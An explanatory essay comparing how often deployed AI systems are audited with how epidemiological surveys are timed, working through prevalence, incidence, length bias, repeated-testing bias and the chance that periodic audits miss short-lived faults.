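# Audit intervals for deployed AI systems, compared with the timing of epidemiological surveys

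## Surveys, audits and the timescales they must match

An AI audit examines an AI system, and usually the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards. When auditors repeat the examination on a schedule, the time from one audit to the next is the audit interval, T. Suppose T is three months, and an auditor finds no fault in a retailer's customer-service chatbot in early January. In mid-February an employee loads an outdated policy document, and the chatbot begins to quote the wrong refund terms. A week later a colleague replaces the document for an unrelated reason, which also corrects the fault. The April audit correctly finds nothing wrong, but the two clean audits are not evidence that the chatbot quoted the right terms in February.

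Epidemiologists know that the schedule of a survey limits what they can learn from it, because an infection that lasts a week can come and go between two visits. Whether their findings about survey timing hold for AI audits depends on how closely an audit resembles a survey, and on how long faults last compared with infections.

### Going to look, and waiting to hear

In an epidemiological survey, a team looks for cases by drawing a sample from a population, contacting everyone in it and applying the same test to each person. Anyone who meets the case definition counts as a case. The *Epidemiology Glossary* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes a case definition as a set of standard criteria for deciding whether a person has a particular disease. One round records each person's state at a single moment, without showing what happened before or after. Repeated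 rounds give a series of these snapshots with gaps between them.

The cheaper method is passive surveillance, in which the health service relies on others to report cases. It runs all year, but it finds mainly people who feel ill enough to see a doctor. Estimates of how many infected people have no symptoms vary. *Modeling Seasonal Influenza Outbreak in a Closed College Campus* cites a review of experiments in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers with influenza, and about a third of the volunteers had no symptoms. CDC cites a household study in which only 8 percent of people who tested positive had no symptoms.

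Public knowledge of AI failures comes largely from passive surveillance, through databases that collect news reports of incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count from such a database combines how readily people report incidents, how widely the systems are used, and how often a given amount of use does harm. They draw on epidemiology because AI systems, like pathogens, "interact with populations of unknown size". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also borrows nowcasting, which corrects the latest figures for cases that have occurred but that nobody has reported yet. Both works apply public health methods to unsolicited reports. An audit is closer to a survey, because someone chooses to collect the data.

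An audit is broader than a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit may therefore include many evaluations, along with interviews and extensive reading. Developers now commonly run evaluations before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that these mostly take place in controlled settings, which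 leave out the conditions of real use, and that the same system may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Both are reasons to keep measuring after release.

The tests an auditor runs on a system show how it behaves at the time of testing, much as a nasal swab tests for infection on the day it is taken. Logs can also show earlier behaviour. An auditor who opened the retailer's complaints file in April might well find the February fault, provided that customers had complained and somebody had kept the file. The rough equivalent in a survey is the question "have you had a fever in the past month?", which covers an earlier period and depends on memory.

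Continuous monitoring, in which automated checks run constantly on a system in use, leaves no gaps of this kind in the things it checks. Brundage and colleagues want it to catch changes that might invalidate an earlier audit. The term is loose in practice, though. Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement as monitoring, and practitioners at the workshops behind their report asked "Does continuous really mean continuous?" and how monitoring differs from an audit. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use "auditing" to mean continuous statistical monitoring, throughout a system's life, for violations of set constraints such as fairness or safety. Auditing in that sense has almost no intervals, so the comparison with surveys needs the narrower sense, in which an audit starts on one date and ends on another, and the auditor does not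 look again until the next audit.

An event can also trigger an audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which covers fairness audits of language models that companies rent from a provider, argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model, so a deprecation notice or a changed model fingerprint should trigger a new audit. Such triggers help only with events that someone has thought to list. The retailer's chatbot kept the same model and only a document changed, so these two triggers would not have started an audit.

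### The course of one infection

Influenza is familiar and fast, and it shows most of the terms at work. Say that someone catches it on Monday morning.

In the volunteer experiments, the amount of virus that people shed rose sharply between 12 and 24 hours after infection. The latent period, the time between catching an infection and being able to pass it on, is less than a day here, so short that *Modeling Seasonal Influenza Outbreak in a Closed College Campus* leaves it out of its model. The CDC glossary uses a similar term, "latency period", for the silent stage of a chronic disease before symptoms appear. The incubation period, the time from infection to the first symptoms, is typically about two days and ranges from one to four, according to CDC's *How Flu Spreads*. It matters a great deal to passive surveillance because people rarely report an illness they do not yet feel.

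A survey team with a test does not need to wait for symptoms. According to CDC, the virus is detectable in most people from one day before symptoms, which for this patient is Tuesday. A swab on Monday afternoon would probably come back negative even though the infection had begun. The detection lag, λ, is the delay between the start of an infection or failure and the first moment a test could show it. For this patient, it is about a day. Even after the lag, a test may miss an infection or failure. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it detects a fault that is present at the time of testing.

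The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania defines the infectious period as the time when you can spread the virus to others. For influenza, this runs from about a day before symptoms to five to seven days after, which is nearly the same period in which a test can detect the virus. The two periods may not match so closely for other infections.

Duration, D, is how long one infection stays present and detectable. CDC's figures would put it at six to eight days, while the volunteers shed virus for just under five days on average. The gap is smaller than it looks because CDC says "up to" and so describes the long end. The average is the right figure for the arithmetic below.

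Most of these terms apply directly to AI. The duration of the chatbot's fault was a week. The latent period applies only to faults that spread from one system to another, for instance through files that several AI agents share. Detection lag, λ, is harder to specify because it depends on the test as well as the fault, as it does with swabs. For example, a scheduling agent that has stored a wrong rule about public holidays will work perfectly until a holiday comes up. An auditor who only watches it work may not find the fault for months, while one who asks it about holidays will find it without any lag.

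### How many at once

Incidence is the rate at which new cases begin. Prevalence is the share of a population that has the disease at a given moment. The CDC glossary calls this point prevalence, to distinguish it from period prevalence, which counts everyone who had the disease at any time during a given period.

A simple identity links incidence and prevalence. As YHEC's *Prevalence* (2016), a glossary entry from a British health economics consultancy, states it, in a steady state and when prevalence is low,

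P = I × D

where P is prevalence, I is incidence and D is the average duration. Take a town of 10,000 people in which 20 catch influenza every day and each stays infected for five days. Incidence is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 percent a day. Multiplying by five days gives a prevalence of 1 percent, so on any given day 100 people have influenza. It is easy to see why. If 100 people have it and each keeps it for five days, then 20 recover each day, exactly as many as fall ill, and the total stays where it is.

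The formula P = I × D requires both low prevalence and a steady state. Prevalence must be low because people who already have influenza cannot catch it, so incidence strictly applies only to everyone else. The exact relation is P/(1 − P) = I × D. When I × D is 0.01, this gives a prevalence of 0.99 percent instead of 1 percent, a negligible difference. When I × D is 1, it gives 50 percent instead of 100 percent. The steady state is the condition more likely to fail. In a growing outbreak, new cases outnumber recoveries, most of the people who are ill have only just fallen ill, and prevalence is below I × D.

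The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose 2,000 shops each run their own copy of an assistant, ten copies a week develop a fault, and each fault lasts two weeks. Then 20 copies, or 1 percent, are faulty at any time. If only one copy a week developed a fault, but each fault lasted 20 weeks, there would also be 20 faulty copies at any time. Checking all 2,000 shops at one moment would give the same figure in both cases, although the first has ten times as many new faults and probably needs a different repair.

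For a single system, prevalence is the share of time it is faulty, so a chatbot with four one-week faults a year has a prevalence of about 8 percent. The meaning of prevalence therefore depends on the population. Mengesha and colleagues let the analyst count people, systems, conversations or deployments, as long as the choice is explicit.

### Timescales of the failure and of the audit

Four timescales describe a failure:

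- Time to onset, which is how long the system runs before the failure begins. If failures begin at a constant rate, its average is one divided by the incidence.
- Detection lag (λ).
- Duration (D).
- Doubling time, for failures that spread. If cases multiply early on at an exponential growth rate r, they double every 0.69/r. A growth rate of 10 percent a day means a doubling about once a week.

An audit has three of its own:

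- The audit interval (T).
- The length of the examination.
- The delay until someone acts on the result.

Discussions of how often to audit tend to concentrate on the interval between audits, but the audit itself and the delay before a fault is repaired can take just as long. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that preparation, fieldwork and reporting for a formal internal audit often take several weeks. Brundage and colleagues expect even the lightest of their four grades of outside audit to take from several weeks to a few months and cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. They expect the next grade up to take several months. A quarterly audit that took three months would barely finish before the next one was due. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that a deployed model has to be repaired quickly and while it is in use, which rules out retraining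 it in full. A reported fault therefore continues to do harm until somebody works out another way to remove it.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed at which each element changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, a new release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated checks would monitor the live system's behaviour. This is sensible but incomplete, because the speed at which a component changes is not the same as the duration or doubling time of the faults it produces. The retailer might revise its policy documents once a year and still have a fault that lasts a week.

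### Three ways to go wrong

A complaint that checks on a system are "too far apart" can refer to three separate errors, and each can occur without the others.

One error is to mistake a count of new cases over a period for prevalence. In the town above, 600 people catch influenza in 30 days, but only about 100 have it on any one day. Both figures are correct, as is a period prevalence of 7 percent, which includes the 100 who were already ill when the month began, but the 600 is not the number of people who are ill now. The error depends on how the duration D compares with the counting period θ, the time over which new cases are added into one figure. Mosbah, Zekri and colleagues (2019) warn in *Dynamics of disease spread. Effect of the characteristic times* that survey periods have to fit the timescales of the infection. This warning is about θ, not the gap between visits. The error can occur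 whatever the audit interval, since a company that logs every fault the moment it begins can still misread its quarterly total as the number of faults now present.

An audit can also miss a short episode altogether, as the April audit missed the wrong refund terms. This can happen with a single fault in a single system, even if nothing spreads. The risk depends on how the episode's duration D compares with the audit interval T. Long episodes are more likely than short ones to coincide with an audit, so they are overrepresented in audit findings. Statisticians call this length bias.

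The remaining error is finding a spreading failure late. Suppose a harmful instruction passes from one AI agent to the next through shared files, and no agent ever loses it. A sufficiently sensitive test at the next audit will find it, but the number of affected agents will have kept doubling until then. The damage depends on how the doubling time compares with the whole wait: the time from the start of the failure to the next audit, the examination itself, and the delay before anyone acts. Detection lag can lengthen this wait, because an audit that falls within the lag finds nothing and the failure keeps growing until the next one.

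## Counting cases over a survey period

Mosbah and colleagues simulated an outbreak to study how much a count of new cases can differ from prevalence. They knew exactly how many simulated people were infected each day, so they could compare that number with the total of new cases over any counting period θ.

### The simulated outbreak

The simulated population has 100,000 members. Each starts out either susceptible to the infection or already immune, and then one susceptible person becomes infectious. The simulation advances a day at a time, and anyone who catches the infection moves through the four states of what epidemiologists call a susceptible-exposed-infectious-removed (SEIR) model:

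1. A susceptible person can catch the infection.
2. An exposed person has caught it and is in the latent period.
3. An infectious person passes it to each susceptible contact with a fixed probability per day.
4. A removed person has recovered, and can neither catch it nor pass it on.

The contacts form a small-world network, which adds random long-distance links to a chain of neighbours. Each person has two permanent neighbours, representing family and people nearby, and about 40 other contacts who change every day. Mosbah and colleagues chose 40 as the number of children a pupil might meet in a school class. They averaged their results over 1,000 runs to reduce random variation.

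The network affects how fast the infection spreads, but the results about counting depend on something simpler. The latent period is the same for everyone, and so is the infectious period, so every infection lasts exactly the same total time, D. (D here includes the latent period, as if a test could detect the infection from the first day.)

The survey is idealised too. The health service learns of every new infection on the day it happens and adds these up over θ days to produce one figure.

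### Five counting periods

Mosbah and colleagues made the comparison for two imaginary diseases. One has a latent period of eight days and an infectious period of five, and the other has these the other way round, so D is 13 days for both. For the disease with the eight-day latent period, the results are:

| Counting period θ | What the total comes to |
|---|---|
| Under 8 days | Fewer than the people now in the latent period |
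| 8 days | Exactly the people now in the latent period |
| Between 8 and 13 days | Everyone in the latent period and some of the infectious |
| 13 days | Exactly the people who now have the infection |
| Over 13 days | More than the people who now have the infection |

The people in the latent period are those who caught the infection in the last eight days, and the people who still have the infection are those who caught it in the last 13. A 30-day total also includes people who caught it in the 17 days before that and have since recovered.

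The printed formula for the survey total should integrate the rate of new infections. Instead, it integrates the rate of change of the number of people in the latent period, which elsewhere in the paper is the number entering that period minus the number leaving it. This would give only the net change, which is zero in a flat outbreak however many people fell ill. The accompanying text describes a survey that reports "all newly infected individuals", and the five results hold only if the survey total counts all of these people.

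When Mosbah and colleagues say that surveys "overestimate or underestimate" the infection, they are comparing the totals with prevalence. The simulation records cases every day, with no gaps between visits, and θ only determines how many days go into each total. A team that swabbed a random sample of the population once every 30 days would get an unbiased estimate of prevalence each time. Swabbing every 13 days would give more estimates, but each would be no more accurate. The paper therefore doesn't show that the audit interval T should equal the duration of a fault.

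Mosbah and colleagues recommend setting θ equal to either the latent period or D. For a health service that does not know which period to use, they suggest surveying daily for the first two weeks, comparing the results for different counting periods, and adopting the period whose results come closest to the daily survey's.

Starting with frequent measurements is sensible, but two weeks of them may not be enough. The paper gives two incompatible sets of times for measles. Its description of the model has a latent period of 10 to 12 days and an infectious period of four to six, so D is 14 to 18 days. Later it gives the times as "around 7 days" and concludes that weekly surveys suit measles. If the longer times are right, a weekly total of new cases in a steady outbreak would be only 40 to 50 percent of prevalence, and a two-week trial would end at about the same time as the first infections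 it recorded.

The discrepancy also affects how to read the paper's only real measles data, which the health authorities in Oran, Algeria, collected in two-week periods during 2011. The number of cases went up and down instead of rising exponentially, and Mosbah and colleagues attribute this to the long counting period. But their simulation oscillates when the latent period is much longer than the infectious period, as it is with the longer measles times, so the ups and downs in Oran may have been real.

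### How large the overcount is

Mosbah and colleagues give the direction of the error but no formula for its size. One follows from their assumptions in a few lines. Suppose that new infections are growing exponentially at rate r and have now reached i per day. Adding up the new infections over the last θ days gives (i/r)(1 − e^(−rθ)). The people who have the infection now are those who caught it in the last D days, so prevalence (as a number of people) is the same expression with D in place of θ. Dividing one by the other gives

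count / prevalence = (1 − e^(−rθ)) / (1 − e^(−rD))

When r is close to zero, this is θ/D. A negative r means the outbreak is shrinking. The table gives the ratio for D = 13 days. Mosbah and colleagues fitted the growth rate of 0.25 a day to a simulated outbreak. At that rate, cases double in under three days. At −0.05 a day, they halve every two weeks.

| Counting period θ | Growing (r = 0.25) | Flat (r = 0) | Falling (r = −0.05) |
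|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 13 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 days | 1.04 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 90 days | 1.04 | 6.9 | 97 |

A monthly total is almost right as an estimate of prevalence while the outbreak is growing fast, because 96 percent of the month's cases began in the last 13 days and are still active. In a flat outbreak only 43 percent are still active, and in the falling one about a quarter. An analyst who checks the monthly total against a proper survey during the growth phase will therefore find good agreement, and may go on using it after the peak, when it is nearly four times the actual prevalence.

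The ratio stays constant as long as r does. Successive monthly totals therefore grow at the same rate as prevalence and are enough to calculate the doubling time. The same is true for any other counting period.

All of this assumes that every infection lasts equally long. Pakkanen, Miscouridou and colleagues (2022) derive a more general relation for a broad class of outbreak models in *Unifying incidence and prevalence under a time-varying general branching process*. Prevalence today is the sum, over all past days, of each day's new infections multiplied by the probability that an infection from that day is still present. If every infection lasts exactly D, that probability is one for the last D days and zero earlier, which gives the formula above.

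The overcount in a falling outbreak is smaller if durations vary a lot. Suppose instead that each infected person has the same chance of recovering every day, with an average duration of 13 days. Some infections last only a day or two, and a few last for months. The 30-day total is now 1.3 times prevalence in the growing outbreak, still 2.3 times in the flat one, and only 1.9 times in the falling one, because the long infections keep prevalence up. The large overcounts in a falling outbreak therefore depend on fairly uniform durations, while the θ/D rule for a flat outbreak needs only the average duration.

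That rule also makes a special counting period unnecessary. Anyone who knows D well enough to set θ equal to it could instead keep a monthly total and multiply it by D/θ when the outbreak is flat. The hard part is measuring D. In *Estimating COVID-19 incidence and prevalence using lateral flow tests*, which covers England and Scotland in 2023–2024, participants tested themselves about every four weeks, and those who tested positive repeated the test every other day until they had two negative results in a row. Earlier work by the same team had used such repeat tests to estimate how long people stay positive. An auditor could measure D in a similar way, by finding out when a fault began and rechecking until it is gone.

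### Testing on a rota

Prevalence estimates can be too high even when they don't add up cases over time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many universities and workplaces tested everyone regularly and isolated those who tested positive. Some analysts took the share of a day's tests that came back positive as that day's prevalence. *Overcoming Repeated Testing Schedule Bias in Estimates of Disease Prevalence* (Schnell, Wascher and Rempala, 2023) shows that the testing schedule alone can bias this estimate, even if the test is perfect and everyone turns up.

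The bias arises because the people due for a test differ from everyone else. If a university tests each student once per calendar week, the students it tests on Friday are those it has not yet tested that week. The others have all tested negative in the last few days or are in isolation. Friday's group has had longer to catch the infection since its last negative test, so its members are more likely to be infected.

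*Estimating disease transmission in a closed population under repeated testing* (Wascher, Schnell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a third of the population becomes infectious over the weekend and nobody else does during the week. Suppose there are 150 students, 50 of them infectious, and the university tests 30 each weekday, chosen at random from those it has not yet tested. On average, ten of the 30 test positive each day and go into isolation, so the positive rate is 33 percent all week. But by Friday morning 40 infectious students have gone into isolation, and true prevalence on campus has fallen to 9 percent, or ten of the 110 students still there.

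How large is the bias when infections occur steadily? Suppose that everyone has a test every T days, that the same number of people have one each day, and that a small fraction p of people catch the infection each day. Those due for a test today have had T days in which to catch it, so about Tp of them have it. Across the whole population, the time since the last test ranges evenly from one day to T days, so prevalence is about (T + 1)p/2. The positive rate is too high by a factor of

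2T / (T + 1)

which is 1.75 for a weekly rota and approaches 2 as the rota gets longer. Schnell and colleagues round it to 2, an overestimate of about 100 percent. Testing more people does not remove the bias if the population grows in proportion.

Less rigid testing schedules cause less bias. Schnell and colleagues simulated 1,000 people over 21 days, with prevalence rising from 2 percent to about 5 percent. When they picked people to test at random each day, regardless of past tests, the positive rate was unbiased. With one test per calendar week, the bias grew during the week and returned to zero at the start of the next. When a person's chance of being tested rose with the time since their last test, the positive rate settled 30 to 50 percent too high.

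Their correction uses the negative results. If a healthy person had a one-in-five chance of being tested on a given day, each negative result represents five healthy people. On the Friday in the example, 20 students test negative, which implies that 100 are healthy. There are 110 on campus, so the other ten must be infectious, which is correct. Schnell and colleagues applied this method to 11,692 students at Ohio State University in autumn 2020. Over several weeks, the corrected prevalence and the uncorrected positive rate broadly agreed, though the positive rate tended to be higher. Within each week, the corrected prevalence generally fell, a pattern largely hidden in the positive rate. One would expect this fall if students caught the virus at weekends and the university then found and isolated them.

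Hay, Hellewell and Qiu (2021), in *When intuition falters*, seem to find the opposite. When English secondary schools tested pupils repeatedly in spring 2021, the positive rate was lower than the prevalence in national surveys, and some people suspected that the tests were missing many infections. Hay and colleagues point out that the rate should be lower, because each round of testing removes infected pupils from the next. This is compatible with the finding of Schnell and colleagues, who compare the positive rate with prevalence among people who are not in isolation. Hay and colleagues compare it with a random survey of a population in which people who test positive are not isolated, so the same rate can be higher than the first measure and lower than the second.

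An audit team with many systems to cover will probably use a rota, and a natural rule is to audit the system that has waited longest. Take the 2,000 shops that each run their own copy of an assistant. Suppose two copies a week develop a fault, each fault persists until an audit finds it, and the auditors work through all the copies every 13 weeks. Each copy is audited 13 weeks after its last audit, so 1.3 percent of the copies they audit are faulty. Across all 2,000, the average time since the last audit is about seven weeks, so only 0.7 percent are faulty. If the auditors applied the fault rate from their audits to the whole fleet, they would report 26 faulty copies when there are 14. Repairing faulty copies instead of isolating them doesn't change this result, because a repaired copy is also known to be sound on the date of its audit.

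The bias is much smaller for faults that disappear on their own. Schnell and colleagues assume that nobody recovers unnoticed between tests, which is reasonable for a weekly test and an infection that lasts ten days or more. If faults last a fixed time D that is shorter than the audit interval T, the factor is roughly 1/(1 − D/2T) instead. For one-week faults and quarterly audits, the overestimate is only about 4 percent. Most such faults appear and disappear between audits, but the share of audited copies with a fault is close to the share in the fleet.

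The queue is still a reasonable way to find lasting faults. To estimate how many copies are faulty, the auditors could also pick a few at random each week, regardless of when they were last audited, and calculate the failure rate from those alone. They should exclude triggered audits from the calculation. An audit triggered by an incident is like a test prompted by contact tracing, because both are aimed at cases where a problem is already likely. When Schnell and colleagues added contact tracing to their simulation, even their corrected estimate was substantially too high.

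### Incidents per quarter

AI companies and public databases usually report incidents as totals over a month, a quarter or a year, so the θ/D rule applies directly to those totals. If the 2,000 copies develop ten new faults a week and each fault lasts two weeks, a quarterly report will list 130 faults, or 6.5 for every 100 copies, although only 1 percent of the copies are faulty at any moment. A company that logs the start and end of every fault does not need the rule, because it can count the faults that are still open.

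Public annual totals are hard to convert into the number of incidents under way at one time without knowing how long each lasted. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual report, for 149 documented incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 2025 total would mean about seven incidents under way on an average day if each lasted a week, and about 90 if each lasted three months.

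The growth in the totals, about 55 percent a year, is more informative, provided that people report the same share of incidents each year. *The Watchtower Imperative* treats the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing the capacity to check systems. The totals alone do not establish this, because if the use of AI also grew by 55 percent a year, the number of incidents per unit of use would not have changed.

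AI incidents also have no typical duration to put into the formula. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, gives one incident number to a crash in which an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without injuring anyone. It also gives one number to a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software, began in 2022 and defrauded more than 20,000 people. Both incidents were on the database's home page in mid-November 2026.

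The number of incidents added to the AI Incident Database in a quarter does not show how many happened in that quarter. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database gained 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026. Some were for incidents that happened years earlier, including a wrongful arrest from June 2021 and an earthquake warning failure from February 2023. Others form a cluster from Kosovo, which Atherton found after noticing reports about the election there and working backwards through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. Mosbah and colleagues assumed that cases were recorded without delay, and they note that irregular delays would make survey totals "completely different from the real infection dynamics".

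Many incidents never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the report must be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. If 80 percent of incidents passed each filter, only 26 percent would pass all six, and at 50 percent fewer than 2 percent would. Some kinds of harm are also more likely to pass than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Because these harms last a long time, they add a lot to prevalence but little to a count of new cases.

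The same study cautions that its figures count reported incidents rather than distinct failures. One fault in a widely used chatbot can produce dozens of incidents, and one incident can have several causes. To estimate the share of systems that are failing now, an analyst would need to know how many faults caused the reported incidents, how long each fault lasts, and how many systems are in use.

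## Failures that begin and end between two audits

An auditor who checks systems at random can correctly estimate how many are faulty at a given time and still miss most of the faults that occur in a year. An auditor who checks quarterly should expect to miss most faults that last only a week, as the retailer's wrong refund terms did.

### The chance of catching one fault

Suppose an auditor takes a snapshot every T days and a fault of duration D begins at a random moment. The wait until the next audit is equally likely to be anything from zero to T days. The fault is still present at that audit if the wait is shorter than D, which has a probability of D/T, or 1 if D is longer than T. The test must then detect it, so the chance of catching the fault is

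s × min(1, D/T)

where s is the sensitivity. For a one-week fault and an audit every 91 days, a perfect test gives a chance of 7.7 percent, or one in 13. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the chance is 6.2 percent. The table assumes a perfect test. AI incidents have no typical duration, so no single row covers them all.

| Duration of fault | Weekly audit | Every 4 weeks | Every 13 weeks | Yearly |
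|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 week | 100% | 25% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| 4 weeks | 100% | 100% | 31% | 7.7% |
| 13 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

D excludes the detection lag, so if a fault lasts ten days and has a lag of three, D is seven days.

For faults shorter than the audit interval, doubling either the audit frequency or the test's sensitivity doubles the chance of catching the fault. Once T is as short as D, a perfect test catches every fault, and more frequent audits only catch it sooner. An imperfect test does better than the formula suggests when D is longer than T, because a fault that one audit misses may still be there at the next. If two audits fall within the same fault and their misses are independent, a test with 80 percent sensitivity catches it 96 percent of the time. Misses are not independent when the test cannot detect that kind of fault,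 because it will then miss the fault at every audit.

Real audits take longer than a snapshot. If the auditor tests the system throughout an examination of w days, a perfect test catches any fault that begins during the examination or in the D days before it. The chance is then

(D + w)/T

up to a maximum of 1, with T measured from the start of one audit to the start of the next. For the one-week fault, a three-week examination each quarter raises the chance from 7.7 to 31 percent. But auditors may spend most of those three weeks on interviews and documents, and only the days on which they test the system count towards w. If they run all the tests in one afternoon, the chance is still about 8 percent.

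Good logs extend w backwards in time. An auditor who can reconstruct the system's behaviour over the 60 days before the examination has a 97 percent chance of finding the one-week fault. Household surveys rely on memory, which fades quickly. Schmidt, Genser and colleagues (2010), in *Sampling strategies to measure the prevalence of common recurrent infections*, assume from published data that people report every day of illness from the last two days but only 58 percent of those from a week ago. Logs don't fade like this, but they contain only what someone chose to record.

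### Why audits find mostly long faults

The chance of a catch rises with D, which produces length bias. Take the 2,000 shops with their own copies of an assistant, and suppose that 130 faults begin every 13 weeks. Of these, 117 last one week and 13 last ten weeks. Once a quarter, auditors check every copy on the same day with a perfect test. On average, they find:

| | Faults that begin in a quarter | Faults the auditors find |
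|---|---|---|
| Lasting one week | 117 | 9 |
| Lasting ten weeks | 13 | 10 |
| Average duration | 1.9 weeks | 5.7 weeks |

Ten-week faults are a tenth of all faults but more than half of the findings. If the company used the findings to decide what to repair, it would probably concentrate on the causes of long faults and might never look for the causes of short ones, which are nine times as common.

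*Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* (Carson, Crellen and colleagues, 2026) had to allow for the same bias in data on trachoma, an eye infection, from two villages in The Gambia. Some villagers were already infected when the study began, and their infections tended to last longer than average.

Auditors can remove the bias by dividing each finding by its chance of being found. Each one-week fault they find then represents 13 faults, and each ten-week fault represents 1.3, which gives back the original 117 and 13. They must know how long each fault lasted in total, and they must find at least some of the short ones. A one-hour fault has a chance of about one in 2,200 of coinciding with a quarterly snapshot. Even if there had been a thousand such faults, the auditors might well find none and have nothing to scale up.

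### Swabs every four weeks

The UK Coronavirus Infection Survey, which the Office for National Statistics ran from 2020 to 2023, faced this problem on a large scale. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (Blake, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) used the survey to estimate how long people keep testing positive. Participants from randomly selected households took a swab when they joined, could take four more at weekly intervals, and then took one every four weeks. The schedule was independent of symptoms, as the D/T rule requires. But about two-thirds of infections are detectable for less than four weeks, so an infection could become detectable and stop being detectable between two four-weekly swabs.

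Blake and colleagues studied the 58 days from 10 October to 6 December 2020, when prevalence was steady at about 1 percent. In that period, 437,590 participants had at least one test. To estimate durations, the researchers needed infections with a first positive test in that period and a negative test both before and after the infection. There were 4,800 of these.

Even when a swab detects an infection, the dates it began and ended are uncertain. If three successive weekly swabs are negative, positive and negative, the infection may have lasted anywhere from one day to 13. With swabs every four weeks, the range is one to 55 days.

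The infections that no swab detected are a harder problem. A participant whose tests were all negative may never have caught the virus, or may have had it between two swabs, and the survey records are the same either way. The 4,800 infections could be a large share of a moderate number of mostly long infections, or a small share of a very large number of mostly short ones. When Blake and colleagues fitted their model with almost no constraint on the total, it produced an implausibly large number of infections lasting less than five days.

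Blake and colleagues therefore used two outside sources. The first was a study that tested people every day for up to 20 days after exposure to the virus, which gave reliable figures for how many infections end within the first two or three weeks. The second was a modelled estimate of the total number of infections in England, which came to about 25,132 when scaled to the size of the survey. Using both, they estimated that infections lasted 21.2 days on average and that about 5 percent lasted 50 days or more.

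The 4,800 usable infections are only 19 percent of 25,132. With the durations that Blake and colleagues estimated, the D/T rule implies that perfect swabs every four weeks would catch roughly 60 percent of infections, so a large part of the shortfall must have causes other than the gaps between swabs. People joined the survey throughout the period, so some had already caught the virus before their first swab. Others caught it after their last swab in the 58 days. Some infected people also tested negative.

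The total number of infections is also uncertain. If 437,590 people had 25,132 infections in 58 days, with a mean duration of 21.2 days, the formula P = I × D gives a prevalence of 2.1 percent, about twice the survey's own estimate. Blake and colleagues assumed that a swab detects 80 percent of infections, which explains only part of the difference, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. Their estimates for the first four weeks depend heavily on the outside total, while those for infections longer than 50 days depend little on it.

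An audit programme that relied only on quarterly snapshots would likewise be unable to tell whether it had missed a few short faults or thousands. Blake and colleagues suggest combining a large, infrequent survey with a small, intensive one. For the 2,000 shops, this might mean continuously monitoring 300 copies for a quarter. If all the copies together had 130 faults a quarter, the 300 would have about 20, enough to roughly estimate the ratio of short faults to long ones.

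A study in rural Ecuador shows that researchers see fewer new cases when surveys are further apart. In *Incidence of Human Taenia solium Larval Infections in an Ecuadorian Endemic Area*, Coral-Almeida, Rodríguez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2014) tested blood samples from June 2009, November 2009 and July 2010 for antibodies to the pork tapeworm. These antibodies can appear and then disappear. The researchers calculated 18,909 new antibody responses per 100,000 people a year from the first two rounds, but only 8,791 from the first and last rounds, which were 13 months apart.

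These rates come from partly different people and seasons, but 277 people took part in all three rounds. Among them, the three rounds show 30 changes from negative to positive, while the first and last rounds alone show 18. Eight of the 12 missed changes were in people who tested positive only in November. Some of these eight may be false positives. About five would be if the test wrongly gave a positive result for 3 percent of people without antibodies, the high end of the published range.

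### Measuring time ill with few visits

Infrequent checks can miss most episodes and still give the right prevalence. In the 2,000 shops, the faults that begin in a quarter last 247 weeks in total (117 last one week and 13 last ten). Divided by the quarter's 13 weeks, that is 19 faulty copies at any time, the same number the auditors find, even though they miss 111 of the 130 faults. Long faults are overrepresented in the findings, but they also account for a proportionally larger share of the time that copies are faulty.

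Schmidt and colleagues wanted to know how infrequent the visits could be in studies of illnesses that people catch repeatedly, such as diarrhoea. They simulated visits at intervals from one day to 28 and used them to estimate the share of time that people were ill. Fewer visits did not bias the average. They only made it less precise, so a trial would need more participants to detect a given effect, in this case a 20 percent reduction in time ill. How many more depends on how the illness is distributed. Compared with daily visits, a visit every 21 days requires:

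- 21 times as many participants if days of illness occur completely at random
- 4.8 times as many if the days of illness come in episodes, because someone who is ill today will probably be ill tomorrow and a second visit adds little
- 1.8 times as many if, in addition, some people have many more episodes than others
- 1.4 times as many if the people with more episodes also have longer ones

The last of these is the most realistic, and it closely matched data from a trial with young children in Brazil. The average episode in that trial lasted 2.7 days, so visits every 21 days would coincide with only about 13 percent of episodes. Yet visiting 969 children every 21 days would be as informative as visiting 674 every day, and would take about 17,000 visits a year instead of 246,000.

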